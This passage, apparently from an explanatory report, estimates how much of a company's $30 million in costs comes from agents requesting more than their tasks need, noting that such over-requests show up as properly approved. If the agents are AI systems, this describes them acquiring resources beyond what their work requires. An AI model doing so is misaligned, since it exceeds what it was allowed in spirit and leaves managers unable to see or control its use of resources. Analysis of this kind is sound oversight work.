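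The division is less clear when agents ask for more than they need and managers agree. Suppose $2 million of the original $30 million came from such requests. The tendency would then account for $2.45 million instead of $0.45 million, but the company's records would show the extra $2 million as properly approved. To find it, the company would have to compare what its agents asked for with what their tasks required.
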